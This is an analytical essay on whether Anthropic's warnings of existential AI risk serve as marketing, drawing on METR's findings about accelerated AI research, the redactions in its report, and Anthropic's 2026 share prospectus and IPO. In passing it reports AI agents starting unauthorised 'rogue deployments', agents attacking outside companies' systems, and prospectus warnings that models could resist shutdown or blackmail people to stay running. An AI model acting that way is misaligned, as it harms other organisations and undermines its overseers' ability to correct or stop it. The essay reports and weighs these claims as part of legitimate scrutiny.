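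The timing supports METR's explanation, since progress sped up at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. METR admitted that some of the other evidence is poor. In informal polls, employees said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave those answers very little weight, because people had answered without much thought and because speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company's by the same amount.

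80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) describes the best-known objection, which came from the philosopher Toby Ord. Mythos came from an unusually large training run, and such runs tend to produce a single jump in ability. If the index normally rises by 10 points a year but rose by 19 in the past year, and 5 of those points came from the jump, then the underlying rate was 14 points, or 1.4 times the normal one. Ord's estimate is also 1.4. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were only the public part of the evidence, and METR said that the rest had made it take the doubling more seriously.

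METR itself raised further doubts. The index measures tasks that are easy to grade, so messier work may not have sped up as much, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models, so it may have been partly catching up. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI then published richer data on its own research and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure. OpenAI's employees still found AI very useful, and many used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of it a day. The two companies may really differ, or one of the measurements may be misleading. Either way, a doubling at Anthropic does not establish one across the industry.

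The finding makes Amodei's call for a slowdown harder to take at face value, because his company was moving faster than ever when he made it. But most of the year that METR measured came before his essay, so the finding does not show that he ignored his own advice. If he had seen the same figures, they may even be why he wrote the essay.

Anthropic played down a figure that bears on the charge that its warnings are a sales pitch. In its public risk report in August, the company said it was accelerating AI development by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private data and concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A company that exaggerated its product's power to attract buyers would have rounded up, but Anthropic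 also had a reason to stay below two, because its own policy required additional security measures at that point.

### The evidence that the public cannot see

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in the newsletter thezvi, Anthropic could redact anything, and METR could then tell readers how much access it had been given, that redactions existed, and whether a finding depended on them. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal.

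Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is sound if the acceleration is dangerous, but a company that only wanted to protect trade secrets would say the same. Others could check the evidence without publishing it. Mowshowitz supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, and a second group of evaluators could read the full report and publish its own opinion.

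Critics doubted that METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR's *Featured Research* states that the organisation takes no payment for its risk assessments, though Anthropic, OpenAI and others have given it access to their models and free use of them. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't depend on the companies for money, but Anthropic can withdraw its access. Mother Jones reported that one co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules so that anyone in that position must leave the project. It also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Bank examiners, with whom Anthropic compares embedded evaluators, work under much stricter rules and can enter a bank without its permission.

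METR's record is the best reply to these doubts. In May METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other faults, the company had relied on a staff survey that METR thought too small and badly framed to show much about the risk. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published the same month, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found that agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", running without permission, though they could not yet make these hard to shut down. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face two months later. An organisation that wanted only to please the companies would hardly have published either report. A more serious worry is that METR's staff share the companies' assumptions about where AI is heading, which no rule about job offers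 would change.

Anthropic has since said it is giving six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. This is more access than most companies give their critics, and it will be more useful if the six can publish their findings without Anthropic's consent.

By 1 December, 80,000 Hours reported, Anthropic had told investors in a new version of its share prospectus that it had crossed its own threshold, the point at which AI helps it make two years of progress in one. Its policy had called for measures to be in place by the time it reached that threshold, to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything happening inside its AI development. Anthropic said only that it was evaluating the implications.

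## Anthropic's share prospectus and its warning of existential risk

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published the prospectus for its first sale of shares to the public. A prospectus describes a company's business, finances and risks to potential investors, and American companies file it with the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic had addressed its earlier warnings to legislators, customers and the public. The warning in the prospectus was addressed to investors from whom it wanted about $100 billion, so it is a good place to look for signs that the company uses such warnings to sell itself.

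The law gives companies a strong reason to list risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in such an offering can sue the company if its prospectus left out an important fact, without having to prove that anyone meant to mislead them. Suppose Anthropic had not mentioned that its models might attack other people's computers, and after such an attack its shares fell from the offer price of $83 to $50. Buyers could claim up to $33 a share, or about $32 billion for the 980 million shares in the offering. Adding a paragraph of warnings costs almost nothing by comparison, and buyers who received it would have little basis for claiming that the company hid the danger.

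American courts have also found that a company can mislead investors by describing an event as only a possibility after it has happened. Anthropic's models had already broken into other organisations' systems. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what autonomous AI can do.

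### What Anthropic told investors

Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report, counts 93 pages of "risk factors" in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus, or about 28%. When SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, sold shares in June, the equivalent section took up 38 of more than 250 pages, or at most 15%. But many of Anthropic's 93 pages cover risks that have nothing to do with catastrophe, such as losing key staff, failing to obtain enough computing power, or losing one of a few large customers.

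In the most quoted passage, Anthropic wrote that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It added that the risk is greatest if people misuse, copy or weaponise the systems, or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes a second passage, where Anthropic wrote that sufficiently advanced systems "could pose" such risks if companies do not develop and deploy them responsibly. Anthropic said it was working to reduce the risks but could give "no assurance" of success.

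Both passages are conditional, and neither states that Claude threatens humanity today. Some press accounts left out the condition. The Week's *Anthropic*, for example, summarises a column that describes the prospectus as stating outright that such technology poses existential risks.

Anthropic was more specific about how its models might misbehave. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company wrote that models could "resist shutdown" and might even blackmail people to stay in operation. Anthropic also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its own successors. A model could pass on flaws that engineers would find hard to detect or correct, and new models might arrive too fast for Anthropic to test and safeguard. CNA's *Anthropic's record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights growing risks* (2026) notes that, by the company's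 own account, Claude already helps build the next Claude.

Anthropic usually connected these dangers to its own business. It warned that a serious accident with another company's AI could provoke a public backlash and strict regulation that would hurt Anthropic too. It also told investors that an AI catastrophe might cause more damage than any single insurer, or possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. This is one of the more informative warnings because it concerns a present limit on the company's insurance rather than a forecast about future machines.

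### Is this ordinary legal caution?

Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies planning to go public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Michael Hiltzik, a columnist sceptical of the AI industry, wrote in the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic took conjecture and aspiration a bit further than usual but that its prospectus was "a fair example of the genre".

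Legal caution explains much of the text, including its conditions, its refusal to promise success and its constant return to business. It explains the warnings about cyberattacks better than the word "existential", because nobody could sue Anthropic if AI killed everyone. But Anthropic still had a legal reason to use the word. Its leaders had talked about extinction for years, and if the prospectus had left the subject out, the company would have seemed to be telling the public one thing and investors another. Lawyers would have wanted the passage whether or not the leaders meant what they had said, so it adds little evidence that they are sincere.

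If caution alone produced such a passage, other companies that work with AI should have written similar ones. Two studies have examined what companies disclose, though neither covers prospectuses. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 annual reports filed with the SEC by over 7,000 companies. Like a prospectus, a false or incomplete annual report exposes the company to lawsuits and penalties. The share of companies that mentioned AI in the risk section rose from 4% in the reports for 2020 to 43% in those for 2024.

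The researchers searched for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". They checked 385 matches by hand, and only two had nothing to do with AI, but they could not tell how many relevant passages used other words. A keyword match is also weak evidence of how seriously a company takes a risk, and the companies wrote an average of only 2.7 sentences on AI risk in 2024. The researchers therefore closely read 444 sentences from 50 companies. Legal and competitive worries were the most common, and many statements were generic.

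*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter standard to a smaller sample. It covered the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. The researchers searched 539 public documents, including annual reports and AI policies, for any acknowledgement of 24 specific risks. A language model classified the passages and people checked the results. Among the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the risks. The estimate for the largest 1,000 is 62%, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%, which is wide because the 100 randomly chosen companies represent 900.

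The two studies counted different things, which may explain why 43% of companies mentioned AI risk in 2024 while only about 38% of a group of much larger companies acknowledged any in early 2026. A retailer's warning to investors that competitors might adopt AI faster would count in the first study, but probably not in the second, which mainly covered harm that AI could do to people and society.

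Saeri and colleagues found that 85% of listed companies developing general-purpose AI acknowledged that AI can discriminate, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the danger that a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Hardly any company of any kind acknowledged dangerous capabilities. The listed AI developers face many of the same legal pressures as Anthropic, so legal caution does not fully explain why Anthropic wrote about models that resist shutdown. Its beliefs or the image it wants to project must also have played a part.

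The comparison left out Anthropic and OpenAI because the sample contained only listed companies. The researchers collected most of the documents in January and February 2026, before AI agents attacked outside companies that summer, and other developers may since have become more candid. Companies may also do more or less about a risk than their documents suggest. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and some of the research group's other funders were in the sample. The researchers say no funder influenced the results.

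### Is danger a selling point?

In *AI might “kill us all.” That's still a savvy sales pitch*, published in Fortune on 9 October, the Boston College media scholar Michael Serazio (2026) argued that doomsday warnings help to sell AI, whether or not anyone intends them to. He accepted that the danger might be real. He added that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history. The full prospectus was not yet public, and he was writing about doomsday warnings in general and the share sales that Anthropic and OpenAI were planning.

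Serazio's own research gives a reason for doubt. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs. In paid advertising, AI companies seem to promise help with everyday work rather than warn of catastrophe. He could answer that commercials are for consumers, while investors want to hear that the technology is enormously powerful.

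Parts of the prospectus do resemble what he describes. In a letter to future shareholders, the founders wrote that to build AI is "to harness cognition itself" and that anything so powerful can serve evil as well as good. They presented Anthropic as a company founded largely to help the world avoid AI's dangers and, according to the Hindustan Times, suggested that it was the best company to handle them. A careful supplier becomes more valuable as AI seems more dangerous. The Associated Press concluded that the combination of enormous risk and potential was in some ways Anthropic's main selling point.

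The risk section is much less like an advertisement. A business that wants an AI agent to handle its email would not be reassured to learn that the agent might blackmail someone or enter other companies' systems. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) quotes the analyst Trevor Noren, who said after a draft leaked in September that "model misbehavior" raised doubts about whether AI companies could keep growing, and that small investors had "every reason to question that path". The SEC has punished companies for exaggerating what their AI can do, so Anthropic could not safely claim abilities it knew its models lacked, although a conditional statement about future systems is hard to disprove.

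### Or did Anthropic play the danger down?

Zvi Mowshowitz reached nearly the opposite conclusion in his newsletter, thezvi. He thought Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. In his view, it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated controlling AI as a routine problem, and played down the danger "quite a lot".

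His point about grammar matters. Anthropic writes in the main passage that systems become dangerous if they are "misused, replicated, weaponized", but it names nobody who would do these things. A reader could easily forget that the company asking for money is building such systems. The passages that the press quoted also contain no probability or date.

People at Anthropic had been much blunter elsewhere. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the risk of extinction above 10%. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* adds that he considered the risk from current models low and was worried about superintelligence. In September Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. The 93 pages would not give investors the impression that people at the company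 expected anything so drastic so soon.

The difference has innocent explanations. Hubinger was giving his own estimate, and Anthropic's 5,300 employees don't all share one opinion about extinction. A lawyer would also be reluctant to print a number that nobody can support with data. But the milder wording counts against the simplest version of the charge that these warnings are a sales pitch. If Anthropic believed that talk of extinction attracted money, it had strong reason to repeat its most alarming forecasts when it asked for more money than any company had ever raised in a share offering.

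Mowshowitz also thought the company had played down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. The prospectus mentions the training run that Anthropic postponed over security concerns. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would allow embedded evaluators but would not slow down alone, as Amodei had already indicated in his September essay. Mowshowitz describes recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan and says Anthropic expects to lose to its competitors without it. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that safety might not keep up.

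Anthropic's contracts make slowing down expensive. Hiltzik puts its commitments for chips and data centres at roughly $500 billion, much of which it must pay whether or not it uses the equipment. Other estimates reach $900 billion. Anthropic's revenue has to keep growing fast to cover these commitments.

However, ordinary shareholders could not force the company to keep racing, because the seven founders jointly control a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The founders could therefore accept lower profits for the sake of safety without asking the new investors, but those investors also could not make them slow down.

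### What the first day of trading can show

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company had set the offer price at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the first trade was at $111.50 and that the shares closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. The Nasdaq fell 2.3% that day, according to NDTV's *Anthropic IPO Raises $81.3 Billion. Stock Soars, Then Slips. What Comes Next?* Together with a private sale to companies such as Google and Nvidia, the offering raised more than $107 billion, the largest sum in history. The Week reports that the shares fell below the offer price within days.

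The 17% rise mainly shows that Anthropic and its banks had set the price below what buyers would pay on the first day, which is common in new offerings. It does not show that the warning attracted buyers, or even that it did no harm, because people who paid $83 and people who paid $97 the next day could read the same prospectus. For the same reason, the later fall does not show that the warning put people off.

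Overall demand for the shares is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, compared with $1.2 billion a year earlier, and a company growing that fast would attract investors without any talk of extinction. Shares were also scarce because, as Roberts points out in *The Mighty ANThropic Goes Public*, Anthropic sold only about 6% of itself. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an estimate that index funds, which buy whatever is in the index regardless of what a prospectus contains, would buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. An analyst quoted in the same article thought that some investors did not want to miss a rare opportunity.

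Many buyers may have disbelieved the warning or regarded it as legal boilerplate. *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), a column in The Business Times, explains why even those who believed it had little reason to pay less. Suppose an investor sees a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone. If it does, money in the bank will be as worthless as the shares, so only the other 90% matters when choosing between them. This reasoning applies only to extinction. A cyberattack that led to huge lawsuits or a ban on Claude would leave shareholders alive but much poorer, so a careful investor should pay less for the shares because of that risk.

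Changes in investors' valuations of Anthropic before the sale suggest they were thinking mostly about money. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that in early October prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion. They lowered their estimates to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after Anthropic briefed them on its finances, and to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. The press had reported the existential warning on 30 September, so investors already knew about it when they made the highest estimate.

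The experiments with warning labels on television programmes are weak evidence about investors. Researchers could run a better test by giving investors a summary of Anthropic's business, randomly including or omitting the passage on existential risk, and comparing what they would pay for a share. A third version that mentioned only milder dangers, such as cyberattacks, would show whether mentioning extinction has an effect of its own.

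Researchers could also test Serazio's claim by measuring how Anthropic's shares move, compared with those of other AI companies, in the hour after one of its executives gives an unexpected warning. A single movement would mean little because, as Roberts notes, Anthropic's value varied by half a trillion dollars in its first two days of trading without any news to justify it. A consistent rise after dozens of warnings would support the claim, if the researchers excluded warnings that came with a new product or impressive test results.

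Neither method would reveal why Anthropic included the passage. Outsiders would need earlier drafts of the prospectus or the company's correspondence with the SEC, which the agency normally publishes some weeks after it finishes a review. If SEC staff asked for more detail about existential risk, regulation explains the passage better than marketing does. Mowshowitz is right if Anthropic's lawyers repeatedly softened what its scientists had written. If OpenAI sells shares in 2027 as expected, its prospectus will also be a useful comparison, because its lawyers will face the same law and its leaders have given many of the same warnings.
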